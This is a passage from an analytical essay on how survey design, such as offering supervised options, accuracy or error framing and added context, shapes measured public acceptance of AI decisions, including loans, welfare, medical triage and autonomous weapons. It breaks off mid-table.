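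If a poll about autonomous decisions compares an AI that decides alone with a human adviser, some of the opposition it measures will be to losing the final say, which respondents might resent just as much if a person took it away. The problem is clearer with loans, parole and hiring, where the applicant has no final say whether a person or an AI decides.

Schaap and Bosse conclude that there is little evidence of a general aversion to algorithms. That fits their data, but showing respondents a summary table of benefits and control also encourages them to choose on that basis. Most polls give no such table, so respondents have to guess how well each option would perform.

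### The usual method

People's judgment of an AI may also depend on whether it is the new method or the established one. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this in two studies with 1,199 people in the United States. In one, participants read that a college had used either a human admissions officer or an algorithm for ten years, that about 85% of colleges did the same, and that they depended on this method because the alternative was costly to set up. The other study used a similar scenario about checking loudspeakers for faults.

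Participants then learned that either the human or the algorithm had done badly in a test. In the admissions story, it had missed 16 of the 30 students who would fail to graduate, and in the loudspeaker story, it had missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers. The table gives the share who still recommended whichever had made the errors.

| Story and usual method | Recommended the human after its errors | Recommended the algorithm after its errors |
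|---|---|---|
| Admissions, usually humans | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, usually algorithms | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, usually humans | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, usually algorithms | 7% | 31% |

Calling the algorithm the usual method removed the human's advantage in admissions and reversed it for loudspeakers. But participants were choosing between a method that had tested badly and one that had not been tested, which probably explains why three of the four groups in the admissions story mostly recommended the untested one. Even where algorithms were the norm, fewer than a third of participants supported an algorithm that had made errors.

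The presentation softened judgments of the errors themselves less. On a scale from 1 to 6 that combined how serious and how worrying people found the errors, the algorithm's admissions errors scored 5.01 when humans were the norm and 4.91 when algorithms were. The score for the human's identical errors rose from 4.23 to 4.60. The gap shrank by more than half, mainly because people judged the human more harshly. For loudspeakers, the algorithm's lower score and the human's higher score contributed about equally.

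Tariq and colleagues accept that favouring the usual method can be rational. Ten years of use suggests that a method works tolerably well, and replacing it costs money. Their description is closer to emphasis framing than to a neutral relabelling, since it gives people relevant facts. It combines three facts (long use, wide use and dependence), so the studies don't show which one mattered.

In polls that repeat a question over many years, acceptance could rise even if no one thinks AI has become more accurate. This could happen because AI has become the normal way to do the task and using a human now seems unusual.

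### Judging a decision without comparing

All of these experiments ask people to compare or choose, and people may answer partly according to what they think the right attitude to machines is. *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) uses an indirect method that avoids this. The study was run from Hiroshima University, mainly in 2018 and 2019, with 529 people, mostly students from seven countries.

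Participants gave one to five stars to each decision by a driver who could not avoid a crash and hit one group of pedestrians to spare another. Some participants read that the driver was human, some read that it was an AI, and others judged some of each. The number and ages of the pedestrians varied at random, so the human and the AI made the same decisions on average.

The AI drivers scored about 0.1 stars higher than the humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same people then rated a general statement, either "It is acceptable that autonomous cars are allowed to make ethical decisions" or the same sentence about "experienced drivers". On this direct question, the AI scored about 0.7 stars lower than the humans. Both results held when the researchers left out the 37% of participants who had approved of hitting a larger group to save a smaller one or answered too quickly.

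The researchers suspected that people answered the direct question with society's view rather than their own. When one version asked for a personal opinion "regardless of what society may think", the AI was rated about 0.4 stars below the human driver, compared with 0.8 for the plain statement. A version that asked for society's view produced similar answers to the plain statement. This supports their explanation, but the analysis combined the human driver's ratings across all three wordings, so it doesn't show whether asking for a personal opinion would also have raised those ratings.

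Another, simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the star ratings concern one decision with a known outcome, while the statement concerns permission to make any number of future decisions, including unforeseen bad ones. A person can see nothing wrong with what an AI driver did and still not want to give AI drivers that permission. Polls nearly always ask about permission, so a low figure is poor evidence that people would object to the individual decisions.

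In a later experiment, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko told some participants that AI was only now getting permission to make ethical decisions, while others rated AI drivers without this news. The news raised ratings on average in Japan and the United States and lowered them in Bolivia and India. The researchers connect this with trust in government. However, they recruited students in Japan and Bolivia, and Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India, so the samples differed in more than nationality.

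### When a supervised system is on the list

Many polls also offer the same AI with a human checking its work. This option is hard to turn down because it appears to keep the AI's advantages and add protection against its mistakes, and polls rarely mention that checking takes time or that a busy checker might approve everything.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* shows how much support for full autonomy can depend on whether people are offered alternatives with human control. It surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,500 more in summer 2023 about seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a medical therapy and releasing prisoners. One question asked how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system". Another asked for the best way to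 make the decision, with four levels of human control to choose from. The table gives averages over the seven decisions.

| Question and answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decision "rather" or "definitely" acceptable | 36% | 32% |
| Best way: AI alone | 8% | 7% |
| Best way: AI decides, a human always checks | 30% | 26% |
| Best way: a human decides with AI advice | 42% | 41% |
| Best way: a human alone | 18% | 26% |

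Someone could use this survey to report that a third of Swiss adults accept AI decisions or that only 7% do. These answers aren't contradictory, since people can accept an arrangement they don't think is best. In 2022, 38% wanted the AI to decide, with or without a human check, and 36% found an AI decision acceptable. In 2023, the figures were 33% and 32%. The closeness of these figures would make sense if most people who accepted "a decision made by an AI system" had assumed that somebody could step in. The published totals aren't enough to confirm this, because they don't show whether the same people gave both answers.

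Including the supervised option also changes the apparent trend. Support for "AI alone" barely moved between the two waves, and the small drop could be chance. But the share who wanted a human alone rose by more than seven points, and the share who found AI decisions "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. A pollster who tracked only support for full autonomy would have missed most of this change because that support was already so low. General familiarity with AI did not prevent the shift. In 2023, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT, but a chatbot's popularity does not make AI the usual way to decide on a loan.

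Later American polls show a similar pattern. In 2026, support for an AI working alone was below 10% both in Quinnipiac's question about medical scans and in Rutgers' question about hiring. Few people choose full autonomy when supervision is also an option, but these figures don't measure how many would refuse it if the only alternative were a human working without AI. A split-ballot experiment could measure this by offering "AI alone" and "a human alone" to everyone and the supervised system to only half the sample, but none of these surveys ran one.

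The phrase "with a human check" also doesn't specify what happens when the human and the AI disagree. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025) reports an experiment from spring 2024 in which 1,606 US adults imagined having a lung cancer scan. Some received results from a radiologist alone. Others also saw an AI's reading, which either agreed with the radiologist's or showed a higher or lower risk. Participants then chose between having more tests at once and repeating the scan in six months.

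| Who recommended what | Chose tests at once |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait | 37% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait | 37% |
| AI: test now, radiologist: wait | 52% |
| Radiologist: test now, AI: wait | 64% |

When only the AI warned of a problem, about half of the participants went against the radiologist's advice. Participants also agreed less with the radiologist, at 4.01 on a six-point scale compared with 4.57 when no AI was involved. Agreement did not drop in this way when the radiologist was more cautious than the AI. Participants seem to have responded more to the warning itself than to whether it came from the radiologist or the AI, although a warning from the radiologist influenced them more. The AI's agreement with the radiologist did not increase their confidence in the radiologist.

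The experiment had no group that received results from the AI alone, so it did not directly measure support for autonomous diagnosis. Its results suggest that people who ask for a human check don't necessarily want the human to make the final decision. Many may want a second opinion that can flag a problem the AI missed but can't dismiss one the AI found. A poll that offers only "AI with a human check" would count them together with people who want a doctor to be able to overrule the AI.

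### Who people expect to do better

Most of these comparisons leave people to guess how the two sides would perform. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, gave participants that information in a conjoint experiment with about 9,000 people. Participants chose between two decision-makers who would either approve bank loans or decide which defendants to release before trial. Each was a human or an algorithm with a randomly varied record. The record showed how many borrowers defaulted or how many released defendants committed crimes, and how often the decision-maker wrongly turned down white people and people from minorities.

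When a human and an algorithm had equal records, participants chose the human more often on average. This preference came from those who expected humans to perform better in the real world, while another group expected algorithms to do better and preferred them. A sample with a different mix of expectations could therefore favor the algorithm on average.

The two groups disagreed much less about what good performance is. Defaults, crimes and wrongful refusals had about the same relative importance whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm. People therefore probably don't judge machines by a wholly separate set of standards, though this doesn't settle whether an AI must make fewer errors than a human before they accept it. People who expected humans to do better still favoured them when the stated records were equal. This preference is harder to interpret, but they may not have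 fully believed the figures.

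## How accurate the system is said to be

Suppose an AI system decides a million benefit claims a year and gets 4% of them wrong, while human officials would get 6% of the same claims wrong. A pollster could truthfully describe the system in any of these four ways.

| Description | Calculation | What respondents still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| "96% accurate" | 100% − 4% | How well people do, and how many claims there are |
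| "Wrong in 4% of cases" | 4% | How well people do, and how many claims there are |
| "A third fewer errors than people" | (6% − 4%) ÷ 6% | Either error rate, and how many claims there are |
| "40,000 wrong decisions a year" | 4% × 1,000,000 | The error rate, and how well people do |

Only "96% accurate" and "wrong in 4% of cases" are equivalent, since anyone who knows one can work out the other. "A third fewer errors than people" adds a comparison, but it would also be true if the system got 40% of claims wrong and people got 60% wrong. "40,000 wrong decisions" adds the scale, but it could describe a very bad system that handles 50,000 claims or a very good one that handles 100 million. The pollster could also say that the system prevents 20,000 wrong decisions a year, which would probably win it more support.

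### Accuracy rate or error rate

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, compared accuracy rates with the equivalent error rates in a study of 468 people, most of them in the UK. Participants chose one of three systems for an organisation that wanted to diagnose an eye disease, screen job applicants, score credit or pick offenders for a rehabilitation programme. System A was 75% accurate and fully transparent, B was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and C was 95% accurate and not transparent at all. Half the participants read error rates of 25%, 15% and 5% instead.

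The researchers expected error rates to push people towards the most accurate system. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were about a fifth lower with the accuracy wording than with the error wording, which fits that prediction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range ran from 42% lower to 14% higher, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

The wording did change what people thought of the system they had chosen. Those who read accuracy rates rated it 0.17 points higher for competence on a five-point scale, and 0.18 points higher for trust. These differences are about a quarter of the typical spread in people's answers, and somewhat larger than the gap between the hopeful and frightening stories in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment.

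The wording may have had little effect on the choice because all three systems came with the same kind of figure. A person comparing error rates of 5% and 15% sees the same ten-point gap as a person comparing accuracy rates of 95% and 85%. Most polls ask about one system, so they are closer to the rating task. If opinion follows a roughly bell-shaped curve, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would move support by about ten points when it is near 50%, but only four or five when it is near 90%. This is a rough guess, because Hunsicker and colleagues didn't measure public approval. They also excluded people who couldn't remember whether they had read accuracy or error rates, which pollsters can rarely do.

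Kim and Song (2020), in *The effect of message framing and timing*, had people solve a problem with suggestions from an AI. According to Hunsicker and colleagues, participants who read that the AI was 80% accurate were more likely to change their answers to match its suggestions than those who read that it had a 20% error rate. But people accepted the suggestions most when they were given no performance figure.

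One likely reason is that people assume a machine is more than 80% accurate unless told otherwise. Hunsicker and colleagues cite earlier research in which people expected automated systems to be almost perfect. If so, stating an accuracy of 99.9% might raise acceptance, even though stating 80% lowered it. Leaving the accuracy figure out of a poll question is therefore not neutral, because respondents assume a figure of their own, which may be too high.

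### How many errors people would allow

Some researchers have asked people to set the required accuracy themselves. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues sent questionnaires in spring 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. The questionnaire described three tasks: deciding who needs urgent care for chest pain, deciding who needs it for a sore throat, and detecting heart attacks from an electrocardiogram. For each task, respondents saw how well humans did and gave the largest number of cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

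In the chest pain example, a nurse missed 16 of 100 real emergencies. Physicians would allow an AI to miss 5, and the public would allow none. The nurse also referred 66 of 100 patients who didn't need referral, and both groups would allow the AI to refer 50. Arvidsson and colleagues found that both groups also demanded more of the AI than of the human benchmark in the other two tasks. Many existing systems make more errors than these limits allow.

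Only 31% of the public sample replied, or about 155 people, compared with 45% of the physicians. Those who replied may have had stronger views on medical AI than those who didn't. The public's figure of zero is presumably a median, since the University of Gothenburg's news release on the survey, *AI must outperform physicians*, reports only that "many" members of the public wanted no missed cases.

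The survey compared what people would allow an AI with what a nurse actually does, so it doesn't establish that people hold machines to a higher standard than humans. If the researchers had asked how many emergencies a nurse should be allowed to miss, many people might have answered zero to that as well. The question also didn't mention any downside to avoiding a miss. Arvidsson points out in the news release that an AI could catch every serious case by declaring all patients ill, which would make it useless. The limit on unnecessary referrals rules out that solution, but respondents set the two limits separately and didn't have to say which mattered more.

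A smaller Danish survey, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023), did ask about both humans and machines. The respondents were staff in the radiology department of a Copenhagen hospital, where an AI that assessed knee arthritis had just misclassified its first patient. On average, they would accept an error rate of 6.8% from an AI and 11.3% from a human. This is better evidence of a double standard, but the staff were comparing the AI with their own work, and the recent mistake may have influenced their answers.

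The answer options can also limit how demanding or lenient people appear. *Radiologists' Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* reports a survey in which 161 people chose the share of cancers an AI should detect from five options between 80% and 99%. Anyone who would have accepted 70%, or who wanted 100%, could not say so.

The best-known demand for superhuman performance concerns self-driving cars. Claims Journal (2018) reported that a study in the journal *Risk Analysis* found the public would accept self-driving vehicles only if they were about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. *Risks of the New Ride*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, expresses this in deaths. If human driving causes 17.4 deaths per 100,000, the public would accept only about three to five from self-driving vehicles. The standard surprised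 Liu, one of the researchers, who noted that some regulators would consider allowing vehicles twice as safe as human-driven ones.

The same improvement in safety can sound large or small depending on the format. Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% fewer deaths, but it raises the share of people who avoid being killed only from 99.983% to about 99.996%. Survey respondents asked to choose between those last two percentages might well be less willing to wait until the technology improved.

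*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers mostly asked for an absolute judgment, such as whether people liked self-driving cars or intended to use one, instead of a comparison with human drivers. When researchers did ask for the comparison, equal safety was far from enough for people to accept self-driving cars. The paper cites Shariff and colleagues (2021), who attribute this partly to greater moral outrage when a machine causes the harm. It also cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer from other people's driving, viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

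Drivers may also be comparing the car with their own driving. If a driver thinks she is twice as safe as average, a car that is twice as safe as average would seem no safer to her than driving herself. If she asks for a car four times as safe as average, she is asking for one twice as safe as she believes she is.

The table shows how far the results differ when the AI's permitted errors are expressed as a share of the human figure.

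| Respondents | Kind of error | Human figure | Limit for AI | AI limit as share of human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish public, 2025 | Missed emergencies per 100 | 16, as stated | 0 | 0% |
| Public, 2018 | Road deaths per 100,000 | 17.4, estimated | 3.5 to 4.4 | 20–25% |
| Swedish physicians, 2025 | Missed emergencies per 100 | 16, as stated | 5 | 31% |
| Danish radiology staff, 2023 | Diagnostic errors | 11.3%, as acceptable | 6.8% | 60% |
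| Swedish public and physicians, 2025 | Unneeded referrals per 100 | 66, as stated | 50 | 76% |

How much better than a human an AI has to be depends on the type of error. The same Swedish respondents were far stricter about missed emergencies than about wasted referrals, as most people would be with a human too.

### Trading accuracy for speed

People often demand near-perfection when they give up nothing to get it. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked US participants to weigh faster decisions against more errors. In February 2022, participants saw 36 versions of an AI program that decided on welfare benefits. The program was one to six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks, but it made 5% to 30% more false rejections. For each version, participants marked their preference from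 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

Among the 506 people who answered from their own perspective, a decision one week faster made up for about 2.4 percentage points of lost accuracy. This figure compares how much each week saved raised the average preference for the AI with how much each extra percentage point of false rejections lowered it. It doesn't mean that people would choose the AI on those terms. In a British study that September, an AI exactly as fast and accurate as public servants scored 45.4, slightly but significantly on the human side of the midpoint.

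That is a much milder preference than a demand for a machine four times as safe. People in the welfare studies also counted an AI's speed in its favor even when it made more mistakes than a human. A question about the maximum acceptable error can't measure this.

In Britain, a week offset 5 points, twice the American figure. But public servants there took four weeks, so a week was a quarter of the wait, compared with an eighth in the United States. In a third study, in December 2024, Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, with speed expressed as a percentage of the wait. The last column of the table shows each result divided by the share of the wait that a week represents.

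| Study | Usual wait | Accuracy loss offset by one week | Accuracy loss offset by a 1% shorter wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 8 weeks | 2.4 | 0.19 |
| UK, September 2022 | 4 weeks | 5 | 0.20 |
| US, December 2024 | 40 working days | 2.5 | 0.2 |

The three results are almost the same on this scale. Perhaps people cared about the proportion of the wait that the AI would save rather than the number of weeks. The match could also be a coincidence, because the studies used different benefits, ranges of figures and methods. An official would still be taking a big risk by quoting "2.4 points a week" for a benefit with a two-week wait.

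The phrase "5% more false rejections" is also ambiguous. It could mean five more for every 100 applicants, or a 5% increase in the number public servants wrongly reject. Dong and colleagues report the first two results in percentage points, which fits the first reading. But in the 2024 study, they told participants that public servants wrongly rejected 30% and that 10% more would mean 33%. By that definition, a week's saving offsets a rise from 30% to about 30.75%, or fewer than one extra person in 100.

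The averages also obscure a disagreement between people who receive benefits and people who don't. In all 36 versions in the first American study, claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points out of 100. Because claimants made up only 21% of those answering for themselves, the overall average was about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points above the claimants'. A government that designed its system around the overall average would mostly be following the views of people who would never have a claim rejected.

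Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, an earlier version of the research, note that the gap reached 13 points when the speed gains and accuracy losses were both small. A stronger fear of errors therefore can't be the only reason claimants were more reluctant. The 2024 choices support this, since claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did, and slightly less weight to accuracy. Dong and colleagues suspect that claimants care about something else that the questions didn't cover. It probably isn't the right to appeal, because explicitly offering an appeal to a public servant made no detectable difference in the British study.

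Asking non-claimants to take claimants' perspective doesn't solve the problem. In Britain, where participants earned a small bonus for accurate predictions, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants predicted non-claimants' willingness to within one point. Both errors are modest on a 100-point scale, but the non-claimants' error was about three-quarters of the 5.7-point gap they were trying to predict.

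### Trading accuracy for an explanation

An AI system that makes fewer errors may also be harder to understand. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, with 2,475 people in the United States and the UK, on how much people care about interpretability, meaning that someone can explain in non-technical terms how the system reached its decision.

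In the first study, participants rated the importance of an explanation for 20 uses of AI, assuming that the system "performs accurately". The median was 4 out of 5, and ratings ranged from 5 for reviewing parole to 2 for organising pictures. Whether the AI decided or only recommended made no significant difference. Two further studies, which used the word "understandable" instead of "explainable", found averages of 3.70 and 3.68 in samples that matched the American and British populations on age, gender and race.

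A fourth study varied the details of five decisions, such as who gets a vaccine or a job. People cared more about an explanation when the stakes were high and when resources were scarce. A fifth study described the AI as 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. People rated interpretability as slightly less important as accuracy rose, but the rating stayed well above "moderately important" even at 90%.

From these five studies, a pollster could report that the public insists on explanations. The last two studies made participants choose by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average, they leaned towards accuracy. They leaned further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made explanations seem more important. These findings are consistent because an epidemic makes it more important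 both to get decisions about vaccines right and to know why someone didn't get one.

People preferred accuracy only slightly. In both studies, the average answer differed from the midpoint by about a quarter of the typical spread in answers. This is surprising because one option was an AI that is "not at all accurate", which is useless however well anyone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which may have made accuracy seem more valuable. They mentioned no equally vivid problem that interpretability would avoid.

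When Hunsicker and colleagues offered more realistic options, participants split almost evenly between a transparent system with 75% accuracy, an opaque one with 95% and one in between. The odds of preferring a more accurate system were nearly twice as high for medicine as for hiring or credit. Citizens' juries that heard evidence on the same trade-off had also favoured accuracy in medicine and explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The public's preference for accuracy over explanations on one slider question is therefore a poor guide to what people want from a system that screens job applicants.

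### Whether respondents believe the figure

A pollster can tell respondents that a system is 96% accurate, but they may not believe it. Someone who thinks companies exaggerate might treat 96% as 85%, and would then be judging a less accurate system than the one described. Such doubt may be why some of Bansak and Paulson's participants still preferred a human when the human and the algorithm had equal records.

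Most people seem to understand a stated accuracy figure. *EUCA* (2021) reports interviews in which people without technical training looked at different explanations of an AI's output. Almost all understood an accuracy or error rate, and seeing one made most of them realise that the AI would sometimes be wrong. Many had trouble with a margin of error for a numerical prediction, such as the price of a house. Simple percentages are therefore a reasonable choice for a poll, although respondents may understand a percentage without believing it.

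The welfare studies show that people use the figures, since their preferences changed steadily with speed and accuracy. But each person judged 20 or 36 versions in a row in which little else changed, which draws more attention to the numbers than a single poll question does. Similarly, Nussberger and colleagues found that stakes had a small effect on preference (d = 0.12) when each participant saw both high and low stakes, and half that effect when each saw only one level. People may respond much less to a single accuracy figure in a poll than these experiments suggest.

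Pollsters could check whether respondents believe the stated accuracy by asking them afterwards how many mistakes they would expect the system to make in practice. Hunsicker and colleagues asked people whether they had read about accuracy or errors, but that tests memory rather than belief. If many people who read "96% accurate" expected 15 mistakes in 100, the poll would have measured their support for a system that is about 85% accurate.

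### What one number leaves out

An accuracy figure can mislead even when everyone believes it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people with chest pain call a helpline and 50 of them need urgent care. An AI that tells every caller to stay at home would be right 950 times, so a pollster could truthfully call it 95% accurate, although it would miss every emergency. A nurse who performed as in the Swedish example would catch 42 of the 50 emergencies but send 627 other callers to hospital unnecessarily. Nearly everyone would still prefer the nurse to the AI, even though the nurse would be only 36.5% accurate.

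Real systems pose the same problem in a less extreme form. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* tested an AI health assistant on simulated patients and compared its advice with physicians' judgments. The assistant gave the right level of advice in about 84% of the 770 cases that could be assessed. It was too relaxed in 6.9% of urgent cases and 18.4% of non-urgent ones, and overcautious in 11.0% of the cases where that was possible. The researchers had set a limit for each kind of error in advance, and the assistant met only the one for overcaution. Survey respondents told only that the assistant is "84% accurate" would not learn how often it made each kind of error or which limits it missed.

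An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of studies, found that AI tools underestimated the urgency of 2% to 17.2% of cases. The study with the lowest rate counted only errors that could cause harm, which may explain part of the difference. A company could choose a definition that lowers its error rate and still give a pollster an accurate figure.

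The figure may also rest on very few cases. In *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission*, an AI detected a severe type of heart attack in 10 of the 11 patients who had one, a miss rate of 9%. With so few patients, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 41%. Poll questions almost never include such uncertainty.

An overall error rate also does not show who is affected by the errors. Suppose that 100,000 of the million claims in the invented benefit system come from a minority group, and that the system makes 16,000 of its 40,000 mistakes on those claims. Its error rate would be 16% for the minority and under 3% for everyone else, yet it would still be "96% accurate" and make "a third fewer errors than people". If human officials got 6% of claims wrong in both groups, the minority would be much worse served by the system than by the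 officials. The same concern applies to the risk of misidentifying people in drone strikes, where those who approve the system are rarely those it might kill by mistake.

Finally, most accuracy figures come from tests, and performance can fall when conditions change. *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*, an article from the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes a study in which an AI's diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% to 63% in some cases when it had to interview the patient itself. The models in that study are now well out of date, but newer ones can also do better on a tidy written case than with a patient who forgets to mention a symptom. One person interviewed for *EUCA* wanted a self-driving car's performance broken down by road and weather conditions, to know how much to trust it in the rain. If a poll question includes only the figure "96% accurate", respondents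 have to guess which conditions it covers.

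## Public opinion on autonomous weapons

Public opinion may bear on whether autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each one, are legal. Under the Martens Clause, a passage in the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people in cases that existing law doesn't cover. Polls therefore carry more weight in this debate than in the one on automated loan decisions, which a bank can adopt even if polls show that most people dislike the idea.

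Campaigners for a ban treat surveys as evidence of the public conscience. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports an Ipsos poll from December 2020 in which 62% of respondents in 28 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons, 21% supported it and 17% weren't sure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the poll. Two years earlier, Ipsos had found 61% opposed in 26 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition Killer Robots* (2019).

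It is unclear whether a poll can measure the public conscience. Millar and Moon (2015) note in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* that legal scholars often disagree on how to interpret the public conscience clause, although delegates cited it at UN meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and 2015. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the 2015 meeting that public opinion differs from public conscience, since a majority can want something unjust to a minority. Asaro (2015) added in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting* that a poll can be a sign of the public conscience only if it connects people's opinions to their moral values.

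### The 2013 survey and the "killer robots" label

The political scientist Charli Carpenter set out to test whether the public opposed autonomous weapons as much as campaigners believed. For *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), YouGov told 1,000 US adults that several countries were developing weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions without a human. It then asked how they felt about the trend towards using such weapons in war. 55% were opposed, most of them strongly, while 26% were in favour and 18% weren't sure. In response to a second question, 53% supported a campaign for a ban.

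Critics had accused campaigners of using the phrase "killer robots" to frighten people, so Carpenter tested the wording in a split-ballot experiment. Half the sample read about "robotic weapons" and a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons", and the other half read about "lethal robots" and the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". According to *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), the wording had no significant effect. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had.

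That conclusion is reasonable for this survey, but it was a weak test. Everyone had read the same description of what the weapons do, so they had more than the name to judge. Millar and Moon also point out that "killer" appeared only in the name of the campaign. With about 500 people per version, the survey could easily have missed an effect of five points. The result is therefore little guide to how people would answer a one-line poll that asks whether they support "killer robots" with no explanation.

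Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Opponents worried about malfunctions, machines without a conscience, and use by dictators. Many people who had answered "not sure" were also uneasy. One wrote, "Sounds like too much room for error." Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. They hardly ever gave humanitarian reasons, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers.

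Active-duty military personnel seemed the most opposed to autonomous weapons, at 73%, compared with 63% of veterans and 62% of people with family in the military. The active-duty figure is imprecise because a sample of 1,000 adults contains few active-duty personnel, but all three groups were more opposed than the public as a whole.

### Does context measure opinion or lead it?

Horowitz thought Carpenter's question left out too much. Someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones as well, and someone who knows nothing about them may picture the Terminator. Horowitz's 2015 experiments began with a similar question about whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons. With no further context, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure.

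Other participants got the same question but were also told whether the weapons would be used to protect US personnel on ships and bases from attack or to carry out attacks, and whether the weapons were more effective than the alternatives. Adding these details is a form of emphasis framing. Support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary, and Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

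Carpenter replied in 2016 that leading questions can get people to say almost anything. The experiment mentioned the weapons' possible advantages, but no version had them malfunctioning or killing civilians. Carpenter's strongest argument was that a conscience is supposed to restrain people from doing what is merely useful, so if people approve of a weapon after being told how useful it would be, that doesn't show that their conscience permits it. Carpenter wrote in a comment below Horowitz's published reply that the experiment had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions".

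*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) tested how firm the opposition was, and Horowitz denied having measured the public conscience. Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons when they heard no arguments, so it was more informative to test whether they stayed opposed after hearing the case for them. Continued opposition would have been unusually strong evidence for the campaigners.

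Horowitz's best point is that politicians and generals will make the case for autonomous weapons in any real debate. Few people have thought much about these weapons, so their answers to a question that leaves out those arguments may be non-attitudes that would change once they heard the debate. Horowitz also argued that weighing consequences can be part of a moral judgment, and that anyone who claims to speak for the conscience of humanity should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

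Both have a point, but about different claims. The experiment shows that support for developing the weapons depends on the reasons a pollster supplies, but it can't show whether those reasons changed people's moral views or merely outweighed them. Carpenter's question isn't neutral either, because the phrase "without a human in the loop" draws attention to the missing human.

Millar and Moon identify a more basic problem with mentioning a weapon's purpose in a survey question. They imagine a poll asking whether the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People could say yes without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they want protection from terrorists. Similarly, someone who approves of autonomous weapons that protect US sailors may just want sailors to be safe. Asaro had made the same objection in 2015, when Horowitz presented survey results at the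 UN. One solution is to also ask people about a weapon that protects the sailors equally well but has a human operator.

Carpenter had called for an experiment that included the drawbacks, and a University of Maryland survey comes close. In summer 2025, the university gave 1,202 US adults a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Experts from both sides checked the text. After reading it, 74% favoured the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. Presenting the other side's case evidently doesn't always produce a majority for the weapons. But a treaty would also bind America's rivals, so people could support it and still want the United States to have the weapons if no treaty existed.

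### A choice between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion*, gave people an alternative to compare with the autonomous weapon, which Horowitz's question did not. The 999 US adults surveyed in June 2022 read about a UN-backed force fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force has learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander can send one of two drones. A human pilot chooses the target for the remote-controlled drone, while a computer program chooses it for the autonomous one. Both drones would keep the troops safe, so protecting them is no reason to prefer the autonomous one.

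Participants also read that the strike might kill civilians if the drone mistook them for insurgents. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One gave no further information. The other four cited data from earlier operations and gave a percentage risk of misidentification for each drone. In two of these, both drones had the same risk, and one of the two added that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. In the remaining two, the piloted drone was more likely to hit civilians than the autonomous one, somewhat more in one version and much more in the other.

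The paper compares the groups using odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the number of people who chose it divided by the number who didn't. Among participants who read nothing about the relative risk, 16 chose the autonomous drone and 200 chose the piloted one, so the odds were 0.08. Stating that the risks were equal doubled the odds to 0.16 (28 people against 174). The table converts each ratio into a percentage.

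| Stated risk of hitting civilians | People | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
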